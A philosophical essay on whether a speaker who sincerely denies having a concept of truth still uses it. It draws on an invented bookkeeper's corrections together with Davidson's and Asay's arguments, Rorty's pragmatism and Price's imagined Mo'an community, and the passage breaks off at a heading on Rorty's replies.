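# Using a concept one denies having: truth and other cases, in people and language models

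## The speaker who denies having a concept of truth

In philosophy and psychology, a concept is roughly whatever a person draws on to think about a thing. For example, a person needs the concept of a dog to wonder whether the animal in the garden is one. People can say a good deal about which concepts they have, and others usually accept what they say. Truth is a harder case, because a speaker may sincerely say that she has no concept of truth and still correct mistakes, take back claims and argue about who is right. Whether she then uses the concept she denies having depends on what having a concept requires, and on how far a person's description of her own mind can settle the question.

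Mara, an invented speaker, keeps the books for a small joinery firm. "I have no concept of truth," she says over lunch, "I go by what works." She means it and has been saying it for years. That afternoon she finds an invoice for fourteen chairs and changes the figure to twelve, because the firm delivered twelve. In the morning she had told the owner that the timber supplier had been paid, but the bank has returned the transfer, so an hour after correcting the invoice she goes back to him and withdraws the statement. Then the heating bill arrives, for 5,100 euros. Her colleague Piet had good grounds for estimating that it would stay under 4,500, since he had used three winters of old bills, the current tariff and a mild forecast. Mara tells him that nobody could have made the estimate more carefully, but that he was wrong.

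In all this, Mara seems to distinguish what people say from how things are. With Piet, she also separates how well he reasoned from whether he was right. Her description of herself doesn't seem to fit what she does, and it is unclear which to believe. People are often poor at describing what they do, which is a reason to trust the practice over the description. But Mara also gave an explanation along with her denial. A wrong invoice brings a complaint, a mistaken report about a supplier can hold up the next delivery, and a low estimate leaves the firm short of cash. If by "wrong" she means only "that didn't work", nothing she did that afternoon conflicts with what she said at lunch. To tell the two readings apart, we would need cases in which a false figure works better than a correct one. We would also need to know exactly what she is supposed to have or lack.

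### Concept, property and word

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primitivist Theories of Truth*, an overview of the idea that nobody can analyse truth in simpler terms, separates the concept of truth from the property of truth, and both of them from the words people use to speak about truth. Mara's denial is about the concept. On a standard understanding this is something mental, which a thinker deploys in every thought that involves truth. Someone who believes that some of a friend's remarks about T. S. Eliot are true deploys it. So does someone who only wonders whether most of the claims in a late-night infomercial are true, which means that deploying the concept doesn't require saying anything aloud or reaching a verdict. (Not everyone uses "concept" this way. The logician Gottlob Frege took concepts to be mathematical functions and not mental items at all.)

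The property of truth is the feature, if there is one, that all true statements and beliefs share and no others have. A proposition is what a statement or belief expresses. The proposition that Morocco is north of Liberia has this property, while the proposition that Zambia is north of Chad lacks it. Philosophers have long disputed what the property consists in, and one old answer is correspondence with a fact.

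A person can have the concept of truth and know little about the property. Asay, in *TRUTH*, illustrates this with water. To be water is to consist of H2O molecules, but nobody could discover that just by reflecting on the concept of water, and people thought about water before there was any chemistry. A person can even deny that anything has the property. Gamester, in *Nothing Is True*, defends alethic nihilism, the view that nothing is true, and draws support for it from paradoxes such as the Liar (the sentence that ascribes falsehood to itself). He argues that the word "true" could still serve its purpose of expressing agreement and disagreement. In denying that any statement or belief is true, Gamester does not deny having the concept of truth, just as an atheist does not deny knowing what believers mean by "God".

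Truth terms in English include the words "true" and "truth", and also "correct", "incorrect", "right" and "wrong" in some of their uses. "Wrong" is not a truth term in "the wrong glove", but it is one in the encyclopedia's example of Harold, whose belief that vaccines cause autism is wrong because they don't. Mara's remark to Piet has the same form, because she applies "wrong" to something he claimed. So she avoids the word "true" but uses another truth term in its place. This doesn't yet show that she is expressing the concept of truth, since her own gloss, "that didn't work", is a competing account of what she means.

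A simple pattern, the equivalence schema, connects truth terms with plain statements about the world:

It is true that p if and only if p.

Any statement can replace p in "It is true that p if and only if p." For example, it is true that Zambia is north of Chad if and only if Zambia is north of Chad. Zambia is well south of Chad, so both halves of that sentence are false, but the whole sentence is still true. The second half states what it takes for the proposition to be true without mentioning truth, which is why the philosopher Colin McGinn calls truth "self-effacing," according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

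Both sides can use this equivalence. Mara says "we delivered twelve chairs" and never needs "it is true that we delivered twelve chairs". One side can conclude that she is already committed to everything a user of "true" would say, and that avoiding the word is a mannerism. The other can conclude that the word adds nothing for most purposes, so a speaker could live much of her life without it or the concept behind it. The schema alone doesn't favour either conclusion, because two statements can be equivalent without being the same thought. The encyclopedia makes a related point against Frege, who argued that to find out whether a thing has some feature, we must first find out whether it is true that the thing has that feature. Even if the two questions always have the same answer, it doesn't follow that anyone has to settle the one about truth first.

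### Lacking a word, a theory or a concept

"I have no concept of truth" can also conflate several kinds of lack. It helps to separate them by distinguishing a concept from a conception, which is what a person explicitly thinks about the things the concept applies to. Lalumera (2013), in *On the explanatory value of the concept-conception distinction*, begins with the ordinary observations that one concept can go with many conceptions and that conceptions can be wrong. Her first illustration comes from John Rawls, who noted that people with quite different principles of justice still share the concept of justice. If they didn't, they would have nothing to disagree about.

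Lalumera takes a stranger case from Tyler Burge to test how wrong a conception can be. A man learns the word "sofa" in the normal way and applies it reliably. Later he comes to suspect that sofas are really works of art or religious objects, that most of them would collapse if someone sat on them, and that everyone else is deluded about this. He is still rational, since he proposes experiments and would give up his theory if they went against him. Lalumera argues that he has our concept of a sofa rather than one of his own. He agrees with everyone else about which things are sofas, and using two different words wouldn't end the dispute, because he wants to convince us that we are mistaken about the very objects we call sofas.

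If that is right, a person may be badly wrong about the nature of something and still have the concept of it. The sofa theorist never says that he lacks the concept, though, so his case doesn't directly apply to Mara, whose statement is about herself. Her statement could still rest on a similarly odd conception. Suppose she thinks truth is a final certainty that no one could ever question. She finds nothing like that in her ledgers, so she sincerely concludes that she has no concept of truth.

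Another case is the speaker who has no conception to offer. Lalumera cites Christopher Peacocke's observation that people who easily recognise chairs struggle to say what counts as a chair, and that a beginner in logic may reason faultlessly with "and" but be unable to explain it. Peacocke explains this by tacit knowledge, which guides what people do although they can't state it. So it is normal to lack a theory of most of one's concepts. The first-century CE Chinese philosopher Wang Chong filled a book with attacks on popular falsehoods and used three pairs of truth terms in it, but never defined any of them. The scholar Alexus McLeod points out that early Chinese philosophers seldom defined their central terms and preferred to work through cases.

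Lacking a word is also weak evidence of lacking the concept, since a person can notice a kind of thing before she has a name for it. Asay goes further and assumes, rather than shows, that thinkers have the concept of truth whatever their language or even their species. A person can also have a word without the concept, as when a small child repeats "mortgage" after its parents. Mara knows the word "true" but declines to use it of her own claims.

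Lacking the concept itself would be more drastic, because Mara would then have no thoughts that require it. Verdejo (2018), in *Fully Understanding Concept Possession*, defines having a concept as meeting its possession conditions, whatever those turn out to be, and the real disagreement is over what they are. *A puzzle about concept possession* (2005) adds that the phrase "possesses the concept" is ambiguous. In an undemanding sense, a person possesses every concept that figures in what she believes, hopes or doubts. In a stronger sense, she possesses the concept only if she has an adequate conception of the thing, or knows what it is. Mara may well lack the concept of truth in the stronger sense, as many others would, since philosophers haven't agreed on what truth is. Her case is puzzling only if "possesses" is taken in the undemanding sense.

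Mara's belief that she has no concept of truth does not prove that she has one, even though truth figures in that belief. Someone who has overheard chess players talking about "zugzwang" can properly say that she has no concept of zugzwang, using their word for whatever they mean by it. Mara may be using "truth" in the same way, although she would then need to explain why she still relies on other people's understanding of a word she has heard all her life.

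### What counts as a sincere disavowal

Here, a disavowal is a speaker's sincere statement that she lacks a certain concept or doesn't use it. The statement is sincere if she believes it, even if she is wrong. There would be no puzzle about Mara's concepts if she said her sentence as a joke, or if she lied to an auditor by saying it, knowing it was false, to avoid answering for the accounts.

Slogans are harder to sort. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of systems that regulate themselves), coined the line that truth is the invention of a liar. Glanville (2024), reviewing a book of conversations with him, reports that von Foerster wanted the line as its title, and finds the puzzling reversal typical of him. A line written to startle is weak evidence of which concepts its author thinks he has. Poerksen, in *Consequence Theory of Truth*, reads it as a point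 about how concepts depend on one another: truth and lie form a pair, even for people who deny that anyone can reach the truth. On this reading, rejecting a concept aloud doesn't get rid of it; the only way to do that is to stop mentioning it. Mara's lunchtime announcement would then be a clumsy way of doing without truth, though this doesn't settle whether she uses the concept during the rest of the day.

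Von Foerster also had a more serious aim. Groß (2024), in *Wahrheit ist die Erfindung eines Lügners*, quotes him as wanting to make the concept of truth disappear because its use has had terrible effects, including the Crusades and the Inquisition. There's no reason to doubt that he meant this, but a person can only want to abolish a concept if he thinks people have it. He also made some firm claims. In a portrait by Poerksen, he rejects one label after another and accepts only "Viennese", because, he says, he was born in Vienna and that much is certain.

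Ernst von Glasersfeld came closer to Mara. He was a leading figure in radical constructivism, which holds that people build their knowledge out of experience and can't compare it with a reality beyond experience. *The Radical Constructivist View of Science* (von Glasersfeld, 2001) proposes replacing truth with "viability", so that knowing something means having ways of acting and thinking that let one reach one's goals. This is very nearly "I go by what works", and he evidently meant it. Yet he writes that if a rule scientists have guessed at "turns out to be false" when they test it, they must invent another. That one word is weak evidence, since the same sentence goes on to speak of finding a rule that fits experience, and "false" may be his shorthand for "doesn't fit". In any case, he is recommending a replacement for the notion of truth, not reporting that he has never had one.

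Mara does say something of that kind. She means it literally and about herself as she is now, and she would stand by it if a friend asked her in a quiet moment when she had nothing to gain.

Mara's denial differs from an interpreter's claim that other people lack a concept. Scholars disagree about how to read Wang Chong's silence about definitions, but he made no statement about his own concepts that they have to explain away. Lajos Brons first took the silence as a sign that Wang thought of truth as basic and indefinable, McLeod objected, and Brons later granted that the evidence didn't support attributing that view to him. A mistake in such a debate is about a text or how to translate it, and the author isn't there to correct it. If Mara is mistaken about herself, others can keep questioning her and watch what she does next.

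There are three main views of a speaker like Mara. The first, which Asay defends, is that nobody can believe anything without the concept of truth, so Mara has it whatever she says. The second is that a person can believe, assert and correct things without that concept, so Mara may be right. The third is that such speakers may have rejected a theory of truth, or the property of truth, but kept the concept.

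## The view that every believer has the concept of truth

The idea that nobody could lack the concept of truth goes back at least to René Descartes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a 1639 letter in which he told Marin Mersenne that truth is too clear a notion for anybody to be ignorant of it. If Descartes was right, Mara's denial is false, but she could answer that the notion isn't clear to her. Later philosophers, including Donald Davidson and Jamin Asay, have argued that anyone who believes anything has the concept of truth. Mara can't dismiss this argument as easily, because she does have beliefs. She believes that the firm delivered twelve chairs, that the bank returned a transfer, and that she has no concept of truth. If Davidson or Asay is right, her belief that she lacks the concept is enough to show that she has it.

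### Davidson's argument from surprise

Davidson was an American philosopher who worked on language and the mind. He wanted to show that creatures without language can't think, and he argued for this in *Thought and Talk* (1975). Later Davidson, in *Rational Animals*, came back to the question and set out an argument that depends on a claim about everyone who has beliefs. That claim is the part that bears on Mara. Put in steps, the reasoning is roughly this:

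1. Every thought depends on beliefs. Nobody can hope, fear or wonder whether a cat went up an oak tree without believing a good deal about cats and trees.
2. Anyone with the general stock of beliefs that this takes can be surprised to find that she was wrong about something.
3. A person who is surprised in this way notices a contrast between what she believed and what she believes now, and she comes to think that her earlier belief was false. That is a belief about a belief, so she needs the concept of belief to have it.
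4. Every believer therefore has the concept of belief.
5. A belief is a state that can be correct or incorrect. To have the concept of belief is to grasp that one can be mistaken.
6. To grasp that one can be mistaken is to grasp that how things are doesn't depend on what one believes, and this is to have the concept of objective truth.
7. Every believer therefore has the concept of objective truth.

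Davidson illustrates surprise with a case in which he believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds nothing. To be surprised, he has to be aware of the difference between what he believed and what he believes now, which means thinking that his former belief didn't match the state of his finances. A change of belief alone isn't enough. Mara was in the same position when she saw that the bank had returned the transfer. She had believed that the firm had paid the timber supplier, and she now found that it hadn't. Besides changing her belief, she remembered what she had told the owner and went back to withdraw it.

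Davidson's view doesn't require Mara to think about truth while she does the accounts. He says explicitly that he doesn't take all thinking to be self-conscious. He claims only that a believer has the concept of truth, not that she uses it every time she believes something. The stronger claim would lead to a regress. If Mara couldn't believe that the firm delivered twelve chairs without also thinking that this is true, that second thought would require a third, and so on, so she would need infinitely many thoughts to have one belief.

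The most doubtful step is the claim that anyone with beliefs can be surprised in this way. Davidson distinguishes a person who notices that she was wrong from a person whose belief simply changes, and it isn't obvious why every creature with beliefs must be able to notice its errors. A creature might expect food behind a door, find none, and stop expecting it without ever thinking about its earlier expectation. Davidson says that anyone with enough beliefs to believe anything must be open to surprises about whether those beliefs are correct, but he doesn't argue for this separately. He himself puts the word "argument" in quotation marks and warns that readers can challenge his reasoning at several points.

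Roskies examines the reasoning at length in *Davidson on Believers*. In the section *Davidson's Master Argument*, she points out that a creature would seem to need beliefs before it could have beliefs about them, so the ability to reflect on beliefs can't easily be a requirement for having any. Davidson could answer that neither kind of belief has to come first. He takes a similar view of thought and speech, holding that we can't fully explain either in terms of the other.

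The gap may not matter much for Mara, because whatever simpler creatures do, she notices when she or Piet was wrong. A critic who wants to defend her denial therefore has to resist the later steps, from the concept of belief to the concept of truth. He could say that Mara's whole thought was "I believed we had paid the supplier, and we haven't", which sets a belief beside a plain fact about a payment and doesn't mention truth. Davidson would reply that a person who sees that the two don't match has already contrasted what someone believes with what is the case, and that the concept of objective truth is the grasp of that contrast. That seems a fair reply, though it also shows how little Davidson requires for having the concept. Some of Mara's thoughts are also hard to split into a belief and a fact. When the columns don't add up, she can think that some entry in the ledger must be wrong before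 she has any idea which one, so she has no particular fact to compare it with.

### What charity requires of Mara's listeners

Davidson also considered belief from the listener's point of view. What a speaker says depends on both what she believes and what her words mean, and a listener trying to understand her from scratch knows neither. In *Thought and Talk* (later published in Portuguese as *Pensamento e fala*, 2013), he observes that a listener can often tell that a speaker holds a sentence true without knowing what it means. To work out the meaning, the listener has to assume something about the speaker's beliefs.

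The assumption Davidson proposed is the principle of charity. The original principle, as Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, is that the interpreter should assume that, other things being equal, most of the speaker's beliefs are true by the interpreter's own lights. By holding her beliefs fixed, he can work out what her words mean. Davidson later divided the principle into correspondence, which keeps the assumption that her beliefs are largely true, and coherence, the assumption that she is largely rational.

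Charity applies to Mara's denial as well, even though the denial is a single sentence and her corrections and retractions fill her working day. Davidson describes a man pulling on both ends of a piece of rope. We would need a lot of evidence to decide that he is struggling against himself and wants to move the rope in two incompatible directions. If he wants to snap the rope, there is nothing left to explain. A listener who takes Mara to be denying what she does all afternoon is in a similar position to someone who thinks the man is fighting himself. Davidson allows that people can have irrational thoughts and that we can attribute them, but each such attribution makes the rest of what we say about the person less intelligible. So a charitable listener would first look for a reading on which Mara's sentence is true, or at least reasonable to believe. If by "truth" she means final certainty,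 for instance, she is right that she has no use for the notion in her ledgers, but this doesn't show whether she has the ordinary concept.

However the listener reads the denial, he still describes Mara as holding a great many sentences true. This doesn't show that she has the concept of truth, because he is the one using it to describe her. A spider can build a web without having the concept of an angle, even if a biologist needs that concept to describe how the spider does it. Davidson supplies the missing step by arguing that nobody can have thoughts without being an interpreter of someone else's speech, and that an interpreter knows under what conditions other people's sentences are true. When Piet said that the heating bill would stay under 4,500 euros, Mara knew what would have to happen for him to be right. She needn't have put this into words. In a related essay, *The Second Person*,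 Davidson remarks that most English speakers know that "Montreal is in Canada" is true if and only if Montreal is in Canada, although they have no need to say so.

A critic can describe the same knowledge more simply, as knowledge about Piet and a bill. Mara understood that Piet was saying the bill would stay under 4,500 euros. Davidson needs this to be knowledge about when a sentence is true. He assumes that knowing truth conditions is enough for interpreting people, and admits in a footnote that he isn't arguing for that assumption there. It may be a good assumption, but someone who doubts that Mara has the concept of truth has no reason to grant it.

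### Asay's argument from equivalence

Asay reaches the same conclusion as Davidson without relying on surprise or on beliefs about beliefs. He thinks a person needs the concept of truth for every propositional thought, meaning every thought that can be true or false. The thought that snow is white is propositional, but a mental picture of white snow isn't, because picturing something isn't yet claiming anything. Asay therefore rejects what he calls the lexical view, which says that we need the concept of truth only for thoughts we express with "true" and similar words, just as we need the concept of a dog for thoughts about dogs.

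His main argument starts from the equivalence schema.

1. Whatever statement we put for p, the thought that p and the thought that it is true that p are equivalent, and something must explain why.
2. The best explanation is that they are one thought, which we can put into words in two ways.
3. If anyone needs the concept of truth for anything, she needs it to think that it is true that p.
4. She therefore needs it to think that p.

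Mara thinks that the firm delivered twelve chairs. If this is the same thought as the thought that it is true that the firm delivered twelve chairs, she has been using the concept of truth since she opened the ledger. The topic of her thought makes no difference, so her denial that she has the concept of truth shows that she has it only because the denial is a thought that can be true or false. By Asay's reasoning, the belief that she has no concept of zugzwang would prove equally well that she has the concept of truth.

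Asay thinks that Mara's thought about chairs is about chairs, not about a proposition. Frege came close to the opposite view. He noticed that "I smell the scent of violets" has the same content as "it is true that I smell the scent of violets", and he treated every thought as including the claim that it is itself true. Asay agrees that the two sentences have the same content, but he doesn't think this makes every thought a thought about truth. He compares the concept of truth with the concept we express by "and". The thought that snow is white and grass is green isn't about conjunction, but nobody could have it without being able to join two thoughts together. He suggests that truth is part of the structure of a thought in a similar way, and turns the ideas of snow and whiteness into the thought that snow is white. He adds that the things we do with such thoughts all involve truth. To believe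 something is to take it to be true, to deny it is to deny its truth, and to suppose it is to consider what would be the case if it were true. He concludes that having the concept of truth is simply being able to have propositional thoughts, and that to find out whether someone has it we should look at what she does as well as what she says.

He accepts that the equivalence alone doesn't show that the two sentences express the same thought. "Snow is white" is equivalent to "snow is white and 2 = 2", but the second sentence expresses a different thought because it brings in arithmetic. He argues that adding "it is true that" is different, because he can find no difference in how the two thoughts represent the world. Imagining that pandas eat bamboo is the same as imagining that it is true that pandas eat bamboo. He concedes that there is no definitive test for whether two sentences express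 the same thought, so a critic can keep insisting that there is a difference, but it is up to the critic to say what it is.

Even if Asay is right that there is only one thought, a critic can reverse the argument. If Mara doesn't need the concept of truth to think that the firm delivered twelve chairs, she doesn't need it to think that this is true either, because that is the same thought. It follows from the identity only that either both involve the concept or neither does. Deflationists, who think there is little more to truth than the usefulness of the word "true", may well say that neither does.

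Asay replies to a deflationist who says that the concept of truth never contributes to any thought. The reply uses the claim that to assert a thought is to present it as true. If "true" added nothing, we could say just as well that to assert a thought is to present it. But that is false, because people also present thoughts as merely worth considering. So "true" must contribute something to at least some thoughts. This still leaves a middle position, on which the concept belongs to reflective thoughts, such as those about assertion or meaning, but not to thoughts about chairs.

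To make the middle position look implausible, Asay imagines a community whose language has no word for "true". They agree with each other by repeating what the other person said. If they have forgotten a clever remark from the night before, they have no way of endorsing it. Otherwise they can be expert physicists. They tell make-believe from description, they would put "Snow is white" and "Grass is green" together and leave out "Snow is green" and "Grass is white", and they hold that a person should believe in electrons only if there are electrons. Asay finds it highly plausible that they have the concept of truth without the word. (Huw Price imagines speakers who don't even fault each other for being mistaken, and they are a harder case.)

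Most readers will probably agree with Asay about this community, and Mara resembles its members, since she works with claims all day and avoids the word "true". But the example is persuasive because of the sorting of sentences and the rule about electrons, which go well beyond the ability to have a thought. Someone could accept that these physicists and Mara have the concept and still doubt that every creature with a belief has it.

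### The charge of performative contradiction

Mara also faces a charge because she says what she believes. The German philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas accuse certain sceptics of a performative contradiction, in which what a person says conflicts with what she has to take for granted in order to say it. "I do not exist" is a common example. The sentence doesn't contradict itself, since the speaker might never have been born, but it is false whenever someone asserts it. Habermas holds that anyone who asserts something claims that it is true and owes her listeners reasons if they challenge it. So when Mara announces at lunch that she has no concept of truth, she is claiming that this is true. If that requires the concept of truth, she is relying on the concept she says she lacks, and her statement is false whenever she makes it. Asay's view of assertion supports the charge, because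 he thinks nobody could present a thought as true without some idea of what it is for a thought to be true.

Apel and Habermas used such arguments mainly against people who reject the ground rules of argument while arguing. Against Mara, the charge needs an extra premise. Suppose a six-year-old says "I have no idea what a verb is". She couldn't have said this without using verbs, but it may well be true, because a speaker can use verbs without having the concept of a verb. Mara may likewise do something that we correctly describe as presenting a claim as true, and lack the concept we use to describe it. To support the charge against her, a defender would have to show that a speaker must herself understand what she is doing in those terms.

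Davidson does hold something like this. *Thought and Talk* opens with the claim that a person who says "The candle is out" in English must intend to utter words that are true if and only if a certain candle is out, and must believe she is doing so. Fluent speakers seldom think about such intentions, but without them they wouldn't be speaking English. If Davidson is right, Mara had an intention about truth when she made her announcement, and the charge of performative contradiction is correct. A critic will redescribe the intention, as he redescribed her understanding of Piet, and say that the person intends to tell someone that the candle is out. The charge therefore depends on Davidson's or Asay's arguments for its crucial step, and it adds little for someone who has already rejected them.

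It does rule out one reply Mara might give, that she doesn't put her sentence forward as true and says it only because saying it works. Piet can then ask whether it does work. If she says yes, she has made another assertion, and he can ask whether she puts that one forward as true or says it only because saying it works. She can keep replacing "true" with "works", but she can't avoid telling people how things are. The critic who defends her has to hold that a person can do that without having the concept of truth.

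### Infants and animals

If every believer has the concept of truth, then infants and animals either have it too or have no beliefs. Davidson says that they have no beliefs. He discusses the philosopher Norman Malcolm's example of a dog that chases a cat towards an oak tree. The cat swerves and escapes up a maple, and the dog stands barking at the oak. Malcolm thought we could properly say that the dog believes the cat went up the oak. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, so Davidson asks whether the dog believes that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. He finds it hard to make sense of the question, because we don't know how to tell whether the dog has the many other beliefs about trees that would settle it. He grants that we explain what dogs do by talking of their beliefs, and that we often have no better explanation. But he argues that a person who knew nothing about heat-seeking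 missiles might find it just as useful to say, wrongly, that a missile wants to destroy an aeroplane.

Davidson's deeper reason is that he thinks language gives us the contrast between what someone believes and what is the case. He admits that he doesn't know how to show that there is no other way to acquire it, but he offers an analogy. A person bolted to the ground could see which direction an object was in but not how far away it was. To find the distance, she would have to look at it from two places. Two people talking about the same object are like the two places, and Davidson thinks this is how they get the idea of an object that is there whatever either of them believes. Roskies objects that each person must already see the other as part of the outside world before they can do this, and that acting together on an object might work as well as talking about it.

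Roskies also cites a 1992 experiment in which the psychologist Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a toy, put it behind a screen and then added a second toy. When Wynn lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Roskies takes the longer looking to be a sign of surprise, more than a year before the infants would have language. If surprise is the mark of having the concept of belief, as Davidson says, then a child doesn't need language to have that concept.

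A longer look shows that the infant's expectation failed, but Davidson could reply that it doesn't show surprise in his sense, because the infant may not think of anything as having been false. Roskies suggests that the infant might compare an image of two toys with the scene in front of it and trust its eyes over the image, and that this would already be a grasp of the difference between belief and reality. Whether it is depends on what having the concept of belief requires. If a child must be able to attribute false beliefs to other people, then on the usual reading of false-belief experiments she acquires the concept at about four. But two-year-olds already talk about what they want and where they think the ball is, so there would be believers without the concept of belief, and Davidson's argument would fail. If the child only has to register that the world can differ from what she expected,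 the argument from belief to truth may survive, but infants would have the concept of truth before they could speak.

Roskies criticises Davidson's view that thought requires language. Her less demanding reading of "concept of belief" would, if anything, make it harder for Mara to deny having the concept of truth, since if a five-month-old has the concept, a bookkeeper like Mara surely does too.

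Asay accepts this consequence. He expects that humans have the concept of truth from a very early age, perhaps from birth, and that many animals have it too. He cites the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, who thinks that infants get an implicit understanding of truth and falsity from having their expectations met or disappointed every day. Asay also rejects the false-belief test as the standard for having the concept. Children under four don't believe everything they hear, and he thinks telling truth from falsity in one's own case is easier than understanding someone else's mistaken point of view. Davidson and Asay therefore agree that every believer, which includes Mara, has the concept of truth, but they disagree about who else has beliefs.

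### Whether the claim still says anything about Mara

On Asay's account, telling Mara that she has the concept of truth amounts to telling her that she can think. Piet has the concept in the same sense, and so does a dog, if dogs have beliefs. This therefore seems a poor answer to Mara, who was trying to say what is unusual about herself.

A defender can point out that a claim about everyone may still contradict what one person says about herself. A man who sincerely says he has no liver is wrong, even though having one is nothing special. But a doctor who found his liver with a scan would be finding something beyond the fact that he is alive. If having the concept of truth is just being able to have propositional thoughts, there is nothing to find in Mara beyond that ability. Asay says his thesis leaves it to psychologists to discover which creatures have such thoughts, and so which have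 the concept. The thesis is therefore informative about infants and dogs, but not about Mara, since it was never in question that she has propositional thoughts.

He claims only that every thinker has the concept of truth, and allows that mastering it may take a lot of practice or philosophical reflection. Mara may have the concept but be bad at recognising or describing it. Her denial would then be false, but understandable given her lack of mastery.

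We can't tell from Asay's account how Mara will treat a false figure that works better than the correct one. On that account, anyone with propositional thoughts has the concept of truth, whether she would correct the figure at a loss to the firm or leave it alone. Davidson attributes a little more to Mara, since he thinks she grasps that she can be mistaken, and her trip back to the owner's office is some evidence that she does. But a person can know that a figure is mistaken and not mind. If Mara meant at lunch that she judges claims only by whether they work, neither argument shows that she was wrong.

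She could even accept Asay's conclusion. She might say that if the concept of truth is whatever allows a person to think that the firm delivered twelve chairs, then of course she has it, but she was talking about something else. Asay has no reason to object, because his thesis is about what a thinker can do, not which standards she cares about. But then they no longer disagree, and he would have refuted the sentence she used at lunch but not what she meant by it.

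## The view that a speaker can live without the concept of truth

When Mara said over lunch that she goes by what works, she may have meant that she never asks whether a claim is true, only whether she has good reason to rely on it. The American pragmatist Richard Rorty thought that nobody loses anything by doing this. *Pragmatism, Truth, and Inquiry* (2005) quotes the founder of pragmatism, Charles Sanders Peirce, advising people to make an idea clear by considering what practical effects its object might have. Rorty turned this advice into a test, on which a distinction should matter to philosophers only if it makes a difference to what people do.

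### Rorty on truth and justification

Rorty (1998), in *Is Truth a Goal of Inquiry?*, applies the test to the difference between a true belief and a justified one, meaning a belief that someone has good reasons to hold. Because he cannot check the truth directly, he can resolve a specific doubt about one of his beliefs only by looking for more reasons for and against it. So when he is deciding what to believe now, asking whether a belief is true is the same activity as asking whether it is justified. He dismisses doubts so abstract that nothing he could do would resolve them, as he thinks Descartes's were.

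Mara's invoice fits this view well. When she doubts that the firm delivered fourteen chairs, she looks at the delivery note and perhaps asks the driver. After that, she has nothing more to do to check whether "twelve" is true. If she decided to aim at truth as well as good reasons, she would do her accounts the same way.

As Knowles (2026) explains in *Pragmatism, Truth, and Naturalism*, Rorty accepts that a belief can be true without being justified, and vice versa. He denies only that we can use the difference when we form beliefs. He also keeps some uses for the word "true", such as endorsing what someone has said and giving a caution. Someone who says "your estimate is perfectly justified, but it may not be true" is reminding the listener that people may change their minds when they meet a future audience, which may know more or raise new objections.

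Mara could give the same warning without the word, by saying that somebody may find something they have missed. Instead of her verdict on Piet, she could say that his estimate of the heating bill had good support when he made it, but that nobody who has seen the bill could support it now. She could rephrase what she told the owner about the timber supplier in the same way. On this reading, Mara spends the afternoon keeping track of reasons as they change, which she can do without a separate concept of truth.

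This is a good defence of Mara, but in each case everyone accepted the new evidence. Justification and truth are harder to tell apart when the evidence settles the matter for everyone. A disagreement in which both sides have good grounds and neither changes its mind is a better test.

### Price's three norms and the Mo'ans

The Australian philosopher Huw Price accepted Rorty's test and argued that truth passes it. He first presented the argument in 1999, at a workshop that Rorty attended, and published it in 2003 as "Truth as Convenient Friction". Price (2026), in *On the Road with Rorty, Davidson, and Ramberg*, goes back over their dispute. It concerns three norms that speakers might observe when they assert something:

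- **Sincerity:** it is incorrect to assert p if you don't believe p.
- **Personal justification:** it is incorrect to assert p if you don't have adequate grounds, by your own lights, for believing p.
- **The third norm:** it is incorrect to assert p if p is not so, however sincere you are and however good your grounds.

"Incorrect" here means that other people have some reason to criticise the assertion, even if they have better reasons to let it go. Piet's estimate of the heating bill met the norms of sincerity and personal justification, so when Mara told him he was wrong, she seemed to be applying the third norm.

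To find out what the third norm does, Price imagines a community that lacks it. Its members, the Mo'ans, make only "merely opinionated assertions". They criticise a speaker only for saying what she doesn't believe or has no grounds for. We can get close to their way of talking by starting our assertions with "my own opinion is that". If one person says "my own opinion is that p" and another replies "mine is that not-p", each has announced a view and neither has yet challenged the other.

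The Mo'ans could still have the word "true". Price allowed that speakers of this kind might use it much as we do, to repeat what someone has said or to endorse everything in a report they haven't read. Whether they lack the *concept* of truth therefore depends on what the concept is. Asay would say they have it, because their opinions are thoughts that can be true or false. A deflationist might agree, since the Mo'ans can do everything with "true" that he thinks the word is for. Price is a kind of deflationist himself, since he doesn't think truth is a substantial property such as correspondence with the facts. But he thinks other deflationists have missed that talk of truth makes us notice disagreements and try to resolve them.

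### A disagreement about a bridge

Ilse and Tomas live near an old steel bridge over a river. Ilse has read the engineer's report from September, which found the beams and bolts sound. Tomas saw after the January floods that the water had washed the gravel away from the middle pier. Neither knows what the other has learned. Ilse says that the bridge is safe, and Tomas says that it isn't. Both are sincere and have decent grounds.

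Suppose Tomas and Ilse are Mo'ans. Tomas can ask whether Ilse believes what she said and whether her opinion fits her evidence. The answer to both is yes, so he has nothing left to criticise. He thinks the bridge is unsafe and she thinks it is safe, but by the standards they share, both have spoken correctly.

They might still argue. If Ilse is about to drive her van across the bridge, Tomas has a reason to stop her, and the easiest way is to tell her about the pier, which changes her evidence. If she dismisses what he says without a reason, he can criticise her for holding an opinion that her evidence no longer supports. The Mo'ans would probably argue a good deal about a bridge they use every day. But Tomas argues because he doesn't want Ilse to end up in the river. If he didn't care what happened to her, their disagreement would give him no reason to say anything.

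Now suppose that Ilse and Tomas are like us. As soon as Tomas hears Ilse say that the bridge is safe, he assumes that one of them has made a mistake, though he doesn't yet know what it is. He asks why she thinks so. She owes him an answer, and when he describes the pier, she has to either explain why it doesn't matter or change her mind. He has to respond to her report in the same way. Price compares truth to grit because it makes people confront disagreements they would otherwise let pass.

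The contrast is clearer when nothing practical depends on the answer. Suppose the council demolished the bridge in 1931, and Ilse and Tomas disagree about whether it was safe in its last year. If they were Mo'ans, they would have no motive to continue the discussion after each had stated an opinion. People like us might also drop the subject, out of boredom or politeness, but we would still think that one of the two was mistaken, and many people would try to find out which.

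The two communities would also differ in how they judge their past statements. If the pier gives way in February, Ilse the Mo'an will say that she now thinks the bridge was unsafe. Her January statement was sincere and well grounded, so it was not incorrect by Mo'an standards. The other Ilse will say that she was wrong, although she had good reason to trust the engineer.

We do have some disagreements of the Mo'an kind. If you think strawberry ice cream is best and I think chocolate is, we usually don't try to settle it. Price calls these no-fault disagreements. He argues that we can recognise them as exceptions only because we normally think somebody is at fault when two people disagree.

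Price concludes, against Rorty, that a norm of truth distinct from justification makes an enormous difference to practice, so it passes the pragmatists' own test. We can imagine the Mo'ans well enough to see that a large part of how we actually talk is missing from their speech. They are the community that most resembles Mara's description of herself, but Price invented them to show that ordinary speakers are nothing like them.

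### Rorty's replies

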